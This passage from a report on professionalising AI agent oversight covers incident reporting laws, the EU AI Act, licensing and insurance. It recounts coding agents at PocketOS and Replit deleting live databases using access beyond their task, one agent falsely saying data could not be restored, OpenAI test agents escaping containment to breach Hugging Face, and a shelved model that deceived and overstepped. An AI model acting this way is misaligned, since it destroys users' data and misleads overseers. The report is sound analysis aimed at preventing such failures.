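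One obstacle, IEEE-USA explained, was that candidates first had to pass a general engineering exam, for which many competent software engineers had the wrong background. Tim Miller of NCEES said people also had little reason to take the exam if state boards weren't regulating the work.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a leading society of computer scientists, opposed licensing software engineers around 2000. It considered a license premature and doubted that one would make software more reliable. The 2013 committee later raised similar worries about obsolescence and false certainty. The low turnout for the exam doesn't prove the ACM right about the state of knowledge, because people who could get good jobs without the exam would have had little reason to take even a perfect one.

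Agent oversight could repeat this failure. Its certificates are cheaper to obtain than an engineer's license and easier to revise, so they can continue with fewer candidates. But ISACA's entry rules, like the general engineering exam, require people to show competence in an older occupation before they can qualify in the new one.

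## Whether agent failures are reported and investigated

An examiner could test overseers on real failures only if companies released records of them. Reliability engineers and pilots already learn from other people's reports. The retailer's overseer can learn from a failure at a bank if the bank publishes what went wrong. Otherwise, she will know only her own forty agents, and her experience will be worth less to another employer. Secrecy would therefore make oversight more likely to be absorbed into existing jobs instead of becoming a separate profession. The sceptics worry that companies will investigate only until they find a person or a model to blame, in which case overseers would gain neither knowledge nor standing.

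### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to handle reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 through Cursor, a programming tool. The next day, the company's founder reported in a post on X that the agent had destroyed the company's production data (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

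The agent ran into a mismatch in login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. To do that it needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a password, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it could also be used to delete data. The agent sent a single command, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. Nine seconds later, the live database and the backups on the same volume were gone.

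The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered it. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). So Crane spent most of the outage waiting for somebody who knew whether the data could be recovered.

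*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, corrects Crane's account of the backups. It explains that the company also kept disaster copies at another site, but the deletion made backups look unavailable. The two accounts disagree less about the token than they seem to. Crane complained that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab replies that customers could limit a token to a single project or environment, and that PocketOS had used one that covered its whole account, though he concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. But those limits mostly restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. If the web addresses belonged to the live service, a token confined to that service might still have been able to delete its data.

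### The outline of a postmortem

A postmortem would begin with the harm, which was more than 30 hours without current data and a Saturday of emergency manual work for the rental firms. It would then set out the causes and who could have removed each one.

| What went wrong | Why it was possible | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted a volume that nobody had asked it to delete | It had written instructions to avoid destructive actions, but nothing enforced them | Cursor, by holding such commands for approval; Anthropic, by training the model to ask first; PocketOS, by keeping the agent away from live systems |
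| The token could delete live data | PocketOS kept a token with full account access in a file the agent could read | PocketOS, by choosing a narrower token and storing it elsewhere; Railway, by making each token's powers plain |
| The backups disappeared with the data | Railway kept them on the same volume, as its documentation stated | Railway, by separating them; PocketOS, by keeping its own copy with another company |
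| Nobody had to confirm the deletion | Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but an older route for programs did not | Railway, by applying the same delay to both |
| Recovery took more than a day | Crane didn't know that other copies existed | Railway, by publishing a recovery procedure; PocketOS, by rehearsing a recovery |

Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the older route. This change is probably the best remedy in the table, because it works regardless of why the command was sent and also protects Railway's other customers. Written instructions to the agent were the weakest safeguard, which is roughly how safety engineers would rank them. Crane reached the same conclusion and wants limits built into the systems that agents use.

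The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for any overseer to stop it. A good overseer might have prevented it weeks earlier by searching for tokens that an agent could read, or by trying to restore a backup and discovering where Railway kept its backups. Neither task requires much knowledge of how language models work. A security engineer could have found the token and a reliability engineer could have tested the backup, which is some evidence that existing professions will absorb the work of overseeing agents.

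### Blame when software acts

A blameless postmortem removes the fear of punishment, which an agent doesn't have. But an agent's account of events may still be unreliable, because the model composes it afterward and may give a plausible story about the action instead of its cause. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it listed the rules it had broken, which he called a confession. The Verge's "PocketOS maker says an AI agent 'deleted our production database'" advised readers to treat such details with caution, since some of them came from the chatbot. The log of commands is much better evidence than the agent's explanation.

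An earlier case shows how misleading an agent's account can be. In July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, while Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was using the agent to build an application. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told him he couldn't restore the earlier version, but that he recovered the data himself. Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes, according to The Stack. Tom's Hardware also quoted the agent as writing that it had "panicked instead of thinking". That explanation would have misled an investigator who believed it.

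Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes to the system around the agent. Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones, improve its rollback and add a planning-only mode. He also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. The changes were sensible but protected only Replit's customers. Nine months later, an agent could still delete a Railway customer's live data with one command.

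Newer models have not ended such failures, so companies that blame the model and wait for a better one are likely to be disappointed. In July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data, Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The title quotes the agent's message, "The database has been destroyed. I am to blame." In September Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

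Blaming the model can also hide human decisions. Cooper told ABC News that the PocketOS case involved a "rogue customer AI", although he also acknowledged that Railway's older route had lacked the delay. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and said much less about how his own company handled the token. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to the decision to let an agent reach the live system. genxjamerican (2026) argues in *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be* that people have to answer for what software does.

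That is right, but people can answer for a failure without being punished for it. Allspaw's method still suits the people around the agent. Whoever stored the token probably thought it could only change web addresses, because Railway had not warned otherwise. Whoever maintained the older route may have had customers whose programs depended on immediate deletion. An investigator would need to hear from both.

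The model also needs investigating, because its behaviour may be a cause that only its maker can fix. PocketOS saw one deletion, while Anthropic and Cursor are far better placed to learn whether the model does this once in a thousand tasks or once in a million, but only if they look for such cases or customers report them.

### Where failures can be reported

PocketOS had no legal duty to report the deletion to an AI regulator. The table compares three laws often mentioned as sources of such duties with two voluntary channels. "Frontier" models are the most powerful ones. The information on California's SB 53 comes from summaries by Mondaq and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the information on New York's RAISE Act comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* and from Davis Polk.

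| Channel | Who reports | What counts | To whom, and by when | Whether the public sees it | Whether it covers an ordinary company running agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone who wishes to | Harm or near harm from AI in use | The non-profit that runs it; no deadline | Yes | Yes, if somebody submits a report |
| OECD framework and news monitor | Nobody has to; software collects news stories for the monitor | Harm that AI has caused or could cause | No deadline | Yes, in the monitor | Only if the press covers the failure |
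| SB 53 (California) | Developers of frontier models; the public may also report | Injury, death or mass harm, or dangerous deception of the developer by its model | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days; a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Only anonymized yearly summaries, from 2027 | No |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models; the public may also report | The same as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | The office will publish yearly reports on AI safety risks | No |
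| Article 73 of the EU AI Act, not yet in effect for high-risk systems | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | National authorities, normally within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and the gravest disruptions | Generally not | Partly: a company using a high-risk system must pass on serious incidents |

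The European duty could apply to some ordinary companies, such as one that uses agents to screen job applicants. It would hardly affect the retailer, because the Act does not treat issuing refunds as a high-risk use. If the overseer wants people outside the company to know about the 600 wrongful refunds, she can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, provided her employer lets her.

The two public collections have very different totals. The AI Incident Database had reached Incident 1828 by mid-November 2026, while the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. The database relies on editors, while the OECD uses software to sort news stories and includes hazards that have not yet done harm.

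Neither total shows how often agents fail. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 148 new entries from May to July 2026 and grouped 11 of them under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. But he warns that such groups partly reflect what the editors chose to research. For example, many entries that summer came from Kosovo because he had searched its local press for older cases.

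Publicity also affects what gets recorded. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page lists the deletion as Incident 1469, but Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views. The 600 refunds would embarrass the retailer and interest few journalists. Entries can go out of date. The machine-written summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records "significant data loss", although Railway recovered the data. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent loss, but Lemkin got his data back.

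### A breach below the threshold

Companies covered by the American laws may not have to report even serious failures. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's emergency office concluded that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

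Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents had arguably deceived the company, but it was much harder to establish whether they had shown a materially higher risk.

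Arnold and Llerena object that a company may have to investigate an incident to learn whether it must be reported, although the purpose of a report is to start an investigation. They would require companies to report events that were unexpected, showed advanced abilities in a dangerous field or exposed a failure of safeguards. The emergency office replies that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

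A report under SB 53 need only include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally, according to the statute as reproduced by CounselStack. The public can't obtain these reports through records requests. Legislators and the governor can see them, but companies may redact what they consider trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August 2026 that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

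Pressure for stronger rules is growing. OpenAI, which had opposed an earlier, stricter California bill, has asked the state to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In November 2026 a state report prepared with advice from experts recommended wider incident reporting and mandatory independent testing (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)). Both proposals concern companies that develop AI, so they would do little to reveal failures at retailers or car rental firms.

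### What older fields have

Aviation learns from near misses, but hardly anyone collects them for AI agents. When a permission check stops an agent from deleting a live database, the company loses no data and learns that the agent attempts such deletions. The AI Incident Database accepts reports of near harms, but someone has to write them up, and journalists are unlikely to. A few research organizations have started publishing reports of their own. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, disclosed that agents it was testing had acted maliciously on the developer platform GitHub. It told GitHub and other affected parties before publishing, and it plans an outside review. Epoch AI published a report in November after another organization's test agents tried to exploit its website.

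California's SB 53 gives some protection to people who report failures at the largest AI developers, and the state's attorney general must begin publishing yearly summaries of their reports by 2027, according to Fisher Phillips. Staff may still not feel safe reporting, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for an alleged breach of trust, which they deny. The law doesn't cover people who oversee agents at a retailer, and they have nothing like the protection that pilots get when they report to NASA.

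Common categories are at an early stage. A CVE number identifies a particular security flaw wherever it turns up, but an AI incident number identifies an event, so the numbers alone don't show that the PocketOS and Replit failures were alike. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes an attempt to fill this gap by using language models to sort the database's reports under five classification schemes. The project compared eight models with expert reviewers to test whether the models could do this consistently. But neither a model nor an expert can classify the cause of a failure if the news story doesn't include how the agent got its token.

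The largest gap is in independent investigation. When OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine the Hugging Face breach, it gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' activity. Redwood Research called this an excellent precedent, and OpenAI was more open than the law required. But OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. Mission Local reported that it covered 18 days in June and July, although the company had noticed irregular activity in May, and that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

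Transport investigators don't need this kind of permission from a company. The NTSB could fault Uber, its driver and the state of Arizona in a single report on the Tempe crash. In New Zealand, the transport accident commission investigated the derailment of a track maintenance machine and concluded that the railway should not rely on procedures alone (TAIC's *Derailment report*). It recommended physical protection where workers had removed track, and proper staffing for critical roles. The advice not to rely on procedures alone would also have applied to PocketOS, whose agent had rules to follow but also had a token that let it break them.

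### Why companies keep quiet

Companies have good reasons for some secrecy. If Railway had explained on Friday night that anyone holding one of its tokens could immediately erase a customer's volume, attackers would have learned it too. A full record of an agent's actions may contain customers' names, payments and messages. A frank postmortem can also become evidence in a lawsuit, and Crane had contacted lawyers by the time he posted.

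Disclosing failures can be unfair as well as risky. Arnold and Llerena point out that under voluntary reporting, companies that disclose a failure attract more scrutiny than those that say nothing. Badly designed reporting duties could even discourage safety work. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments reveal, it has a reason to do fewer of them or do them less carefully.

Most of these are reasons to postpone a report or remove details from it. Security researchers have long published flaws after the software's maker has fixed them. Railway did much the same: it added the delay, then published its account, all within days. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short notice during an emergency and a full report afterwards, with names removed and similar cases combined where possible. The fear of lawsuits is harder to address, since removing a company's name doesn't help if everyone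 can guess it.

Companies that use agents could start reporting failures to each other without a new law. Banks already share warnings about attacks through FS-ISAC, and retailers could share reports of agent failures in a similar way. An overseer would only need to report that refund agents had started paying out on clearance items, when this began, and which model they were running. Another retailer could then check its own clearance refunds that week.

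## Whether qualified overseers will be required and given authority

An overseer who studies other companies' failures still needs an employer who will pay her and act on her warnings. Some employers will do so only if a law, an insurer or a customer requires it, as the Defense Department did when it made certificates mandatory for security jobs.

### The European duty to assign overseers

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to legally requiring overseers. It divides duties between the provider, which supplies an AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, overrule it, and halt it with a "stop" button or similar control.

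The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. A deployer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, and for a large company the limit is the higher of the two.

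These requirements resemble the ones that Gaube and colleagues want employers to write down, but Article 26 defines none of them. A company could give its head of recruitment a two-hour course, assign her to oversee a hiring agent, and argue that this was all the training she needed. It could also argue that she had enough authority even if she could only recommend that her manager stop the agent. The article also doesn't limit how many systems one person may oversee. Article 14 does normally require two competent people to verify each match separately when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features.

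If a deployer has reason to think a system may pose a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and notify the provider and the authorities. That duty falls on the company, so an overseer who wanted to stop the system could still have to argue with her manager about whether the risk was serious enough.

### Which agents need an overseer

Article 26 covers only high-risk systems. An agent can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a machine, or because its intended use falls within a listed area, such as employment, education or access to essential services. The retailer's refund agents fall outside both groups. If the retailer also used an agent to rank job applicants in Europe, the retailer would need a competent overseer for that agent but not for the other forty.

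General-purpose agents are harder to classify, because the same agent might book travel and screen job applicants. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026. Under the draft, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant material, including the instructions and contracts. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not be enough if the rest of the material suggests that such uses are feasible. The guidelines could bring many office agents within the Act, though providers may rewrite their contracts to exclude high-risk uses.

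Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 suits agents at all. It relies on a person being able to understand what an agent is doing as it happens and to stop it safely, but agents may act too fast and in too many places for anyone to follow. An automatic off switch works only if somebody has anticipated the event that should trigger it. Reversing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none once the agent has paid out money or sent a confidential file. Providers may also know too little about the underlying model to explain its limits to an overseer, because the Act does not require the model's maker to tell them enough.

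They also object that providers must specify oversight measures, while deployers have no clear duty to carry them out. That may be too pessimistic. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, and Article 26 leaves them free to organize their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". The drafters seem to have expected deployers to implement the measures, though courts may have to decide how much deployers must do.

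The Act could also create demand for the less promising kind of overseer. Article 14 describes someone who watches a system and presses a button, so a company could comply by hiring people to watch screens while its engineers kept control of the permissions.

### A delay and a weaker training duty

Deployers originally had until 2 August 2026 to put their overseers in place. Six days before that deadline, amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They moved the deadline to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and education. The deadline for AI built into regulated products is now 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

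The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of both the technical standards that would show providers how to comply and the national bodies that would check that they do. The amendments did not change the qualifications overseers need, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms. Employers therefore have at least sixteen more months to find competent people, but the amendments give them no further guidance on what competence means.

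The amendments did weaken a broader duty to train staff. Article 4 had required companies to do their best to ensure that employees who worked with AI had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use it sensibly and recognize its risks. Companies now have to take measures to support that literacy, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Lawmakers were worried about the burden on smaller firms.

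The training duty still matters because it covers AI systems of every kind, including refund agents. According to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a company needs no standard course, certificate or "AI officer". But the regulator recommends keeping training records, since a lack of AI literacy may count as a breach of the company's duty of care if someone is harmed. Companies will most likely offer a short course to everyone who uses AI, which fits the view that existing jobs will absorb agent oversight.

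European lawmakers have been much firmer about privacy. Since 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required public bodies, and companies that handle sensitive data or monitor people on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. The officer must have expert knowledge of data protection and report to the highest level of management. The employer may not tell the officer how to carry out these tasks or dismiss the officer for performing them. A similar post in the AI Act would have given overseers across Europe a job title and some independence by law.

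### Insurers and buyers

Workers' compensation gave insurers a reason to hire safety inspectors, because insurers paid when workers were hurt. Some insurers are now trying to avoid paying for AI's mistakes. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators to approve exclusions for claims involving AI, although AIG had no immediate plans to use its version. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026.

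An insurer that has excluded a loss has no reason to send anyone to prevent it. Exclusions may still lead companies to hire overseers, since a company that must bear its own losses has more reason to avoid them. But it could instead use fewer agents or accept the risk.

A startup called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company instead wants to make agents insurable. In 2025 it published AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and harm to society. An outside auditor checks the controls of the company seeking certification, and testers attack its agent to see whether it leaks data or misbehaves. The certificate lasts a year, with further tests each quarter, so it may keep up with new models better than a person's three-year certificate. The standard calls for written plans for handling failures and a named person accountable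 for approving changes to the agent, but it doesn't specify what that person should know.

AIUC-1 is aimed mainly at companies that sell agents. The retailer might ask its supplier for the certificate, much as companies already ask software suppliers for an auditor's report on their security. A good result would show that the agent was hard to manipulate, but not whether the retailer's own employee could spot a wrongful refund.

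Governments can also set requirements as buyers of AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to train the people who operate "high-impact" AI and to make sure people could oversee it and intervene. The European Commission's model contract for public bodies that buy high-risk AI requires the supplier to design the system for human oversight.

| Source of demand | Whom it affects | What it requires of people | What power it gives them |
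|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 | Companies and public bodies using high-risk AI | Competence and training, both undefined | "Authority", also undefined |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Suppliers and users of any AI system | Some support for AI literacy | None |
| Insurance exclusions | Policyholders that use AI | Nothing | None |
| AIUC-1 | Mostly companies that sell agents | A named person accountable for changes | Approval of changes |
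| US budget office memo | Federal agencies using high-impact AI | Training suited to the system | Oversight and intervention |
| GDPR, for comparison | Public bodies and many companies that handle personal data | Expert knowledge of data protection | Access to top management and protection from dismissal for doing the job |

None of the AI rules specifies a certificate, a degree or a number of years' experience. AIUC-1 calls for an accountable person, and Article 26 for a competent one. An employer could satisfy either by giving the title to someone who already works there. The Defense Department's list of certificates gave employers much less choice about whom to appoint.

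### The model that OpenAI shelved

Employing a qualified overseer achieves little if her manager can ignore her. The best evidence that oversight can stop something valuable comes from OpenAI, which had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

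OpenAI gave up a model that it had expected to be much better than its predecessor at handling tasks without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. An agent that works alone for longer is worth more to customers, but it is also more dangerous if it lies about its work or exceeds its instructions.

This shows that safety tests can stop a release, as an exhausted error budget can, but not that Jain's team could have stopped this one if Sam Altman, the chief executive, had wanted to go ahead. A judgment that something "didn't quite meet the bar" is also easier to dispute than an exhausted error budget.

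Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Twenty House Democrats repeated this account, citing The New York Times, in a 29 October letter to Altman, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

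If that account is right, the staff had the expertise to see the danger but not the authority to slow the tests. The breach probably strengthened their position, as the Citicorp theft did for security specialists. According to the letter, OpenAI has since paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also announced that new monitors, tested on a replay of the breach, flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. That leaves plenty of time for a person to intervene, provided someone reads the alert and has the authority to act on it.

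### Three researchers dismissed

Three days after OpenAI confirmed that it was shelving the model, news broke that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the first report, they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

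ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides. OpenAI accused the researchers of a "breach of trust" and of violating clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust, but gave few details.

Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers wrote in their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests. They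 also warned that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company.

An outsider can't settle this without seeing the messages. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling what leaves the company, since details of a security failure could help attackers, and it can't easily check messages that have disappeared. But a researcher whose job includes talking to outside evaluators needs to know precisely what she may tell them, because otherwise her employer can decide afterwards that she said too much.

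In this dispute, OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breach and chose the penalty. A professional body, which overseers lack, could have judged separately whether the researchers had behaved properly. It could not have made OpenAI keep employing them, but a finding in their favour would have mattered to their next employer.

These researchers worked on some of the most powerful models in the world, and members of Congress took up their case within a month. Most overseers will run agents at ordinary firms. If the retailer's overseer halts the refund agents on the busiest day of the year and her manager fires her, no member of Congress will take up her case. But stopping forty agents for an afternoon costs far less than cancelling a flagship model, so a sensible employer has less reason to deny her that power.

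### Security chiefs in court

An overseer who could be personally prosecuted has a strong argument for refusing an improper order. The threat of prosecution may also keep good people out of the job. Two American cases against heads of security show both effects.

In 2016, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach at Uber, hackers copied the data of about 57 million of the company's customers and drivers. Joe Sullivan, the security chief, arranged for Uber to pay the hackers $100,000 through its programme for rewarding people who report flaws. The hackers signed agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Sullivan was convicted in 2022 and later sentenced to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

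The second case followed the discovery in 2020 that Russian spies had hidden code in updates to network software made by SolarWinds. In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and Timothy Brown, its head of information security, accusing them of misleading investors about the company's security. A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but let the SEC pursue a claim about a security statement on the company's website. The SEC dropped the rest in November 2025, so Brown paid no penalty, though he had been a defendant for two years.

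Sullivan had concealed a breach, and the SEC accused Brown of helping to present weak security as strong. Neither man was in court merely because hackers had got in, which should reassure an overseer who reports failures honestly. If a manager asks her to keep quiet, she can reply that they could both be prosecuted, which is harder to dismiss than a complaint about best practice.

The SEC supported its case with internal messages and presentations in which SolarWinds staff, including Brown, had criticized the company's security. An overseer who remembers this may raise problems by phone, for fear that written criticism will be used as evidence. That would weaken blameless postmortems, which depend on people writing down what went wrong.

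Liability is most useful to people senior enough to take advantage of it. A head of security can address the board, hire a lawyer, and ask to be covered by the company's directors and officers insurance, as many did after the SolarWinds case. A junior overseer has much less protection and could be prosecuted, like Rafaela Vasquez, the driver in the Uber test car.

### The power to refuse

A licensed engineer has a more formal way to refuse. She must not seal a bridge design she thinks is unsafe. Where the law requires a seal, her employer can't build until another licensed engineer, who has the same duty, approves the design. If her employer overrules her and lives are in danger, the National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics requires her to notify the employer and any other appropriate authority. State licensing rules impose similar duties, and an engineer who seals a design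 she knows to be dangerous can lose her license.

The duty gives her power because her employer needs a seal that only license holders can provide. But her employer may still fire her or look for a more compliant engineer. Most American engineers work without a license, many of them for manufacturers whose employees are exempt under state law, so their managers can release a product without an engineer's seal.

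An overseer of AI agents has nothing comparable to withhold. If she stops the agents, a manager with the right password can restart them. She may have legal protection after she reports a problem, depending on where she works and what she reports.

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose work concerns the most serious safety incidents. They can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. The protection doesn't clearly cover messages to an outside research group, so it might not have helped the three researchers even if their account of their dismissal is entirely true. European law protects workers who report breaches of the AI Act, and the EU's AI Office has launched tools for reporting them, according to DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*.

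The retailer's overseer would have to rely on more general laws. California, for example, protects employees who report suspected violations of the law or refuse to take part in them. If her agents were denying customers refunds that the law guaranteed, and she refused to keep the agents running, she might well be protected. But if the agents were paying 600 refunds that nobody was owed, the retailer would be losing its own money, which is legal. Her manager could tell her to leave the agents alone until after the holidays and fire her if she didn't.

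An employer could give an overseer some of a licensed engineer's power without waiting for overseers to be licensed. It could require her signature before any agent received new permissions, let her halt agents without asking anyone, and allow only one named executive to overrule her, and only in writing. An investigator could then see from the written order who had decided to restart a misbehaving agent.

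## Whether professional overseers catch more errors

An overseer with the power to refuse a request still has to notice that it is harmful. Employers who treated oversight as a profession might make that easier by hiring people with an aptitude for the work, training them longer, giving each of them fewer requests, buying better tools and acting on their warnings. But a certificate doesn't guarantee any of these changes, and an employer can make some of them without one. The retailer, for example, could halve its overseer's queue without sending her on a course.

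Occupations often gain these advantages together, so researchers have trouble telling which matter. Nursing is easier to study than most occupations because hospitals differ in both the workload and the education of their nurses. Linda Aiken and colleagues compared 300 hospitals in *Nurse Staffing and Education and Hospital Mortality in Nine European Countries* (2014). Each extra patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds that a surgical patient would die within 30 days, while each ten-point rise in the percentage of nurses with a bachelor's degree was associated with 7% lower odds. Well-run hospitals may also have fewer deaths for other reasons, but the result suggests that an employer can cancel the benefit of better education by overloading better-educated staff.

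### What licenses do for quality

Economists have found little evidence that stricter licensing produces better work. In a 2015 White House review of twelve studies, stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two. In *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (2000), Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared dental examinations of new Air Force recruits from different states. Recruits from states with stricter licensing of dentists did not have healthier teeth, although dentists in those states charged more.

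Much of this research compares strict licensing with lax licensing. A license may do more good when it is new and many practitioners know very little. Between 1900 and 1940, American states and cities began requiring licenses for midwives, some of whom had no formal training. Mark Anderson and colleagues estimate in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020) that these requirements cut maternal deaths by about 7%.

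Credentials are also a poor guide to differences among the people who hold them. Thomas Kane, Jonah Rockoff and Douglas Staiger studied six years of data on teachers and pupils in New York City for *What Does Certification Tell Us About Teacher Effectiveness?* (2008). On average, a teacher's certification status made little difference to pupils' test scores, but teachers with the same status differed greatly in effectiveness. Teachers' results in their first two years predicted their later effectiveness better than certification did.

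Doctors' specialist certificates, which American law does not require, have a somewhat better record. In a 2002 review by Lisa Sharp and colleagues, certified doctors' patients did better in 16 of 33 comparisons and worse in three, with no clear difference in the other 14.

Evidence this good is hard to find for security staff. Comparing the number of breaches at companies with and without certified employees would not show whether certified employees do better, because companies that expect attacks probably hire more of these employees, and skilled staff may discover breaches that others would miss.

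The midwives are probably the closest comparison to overseers of agents at present. Many people who watch agents have had no training for it, so a short course on permissions, logs and off switches could prevent some serious mistakes. The studies of dentists and teachers give less reason to expect that a harder exam would help much.

### Airport screeners become federal employees

Airport screeners do a job much like the overseer's, checking a long series of harmless bags for the rare one that contains a weapon. Until 2001, American airlines were responsible for screening and usually hired security companies to do it. *Aviation Security* (2000), a report by the GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, describes poor pay and high turnover at those companies. At one airport, screeners started at $6.25 an hour, while a fast-food restaurant there paid $7. Annual turnover at 19 large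 airports averaged more than 125%. Screeners missed 13% of test objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987.

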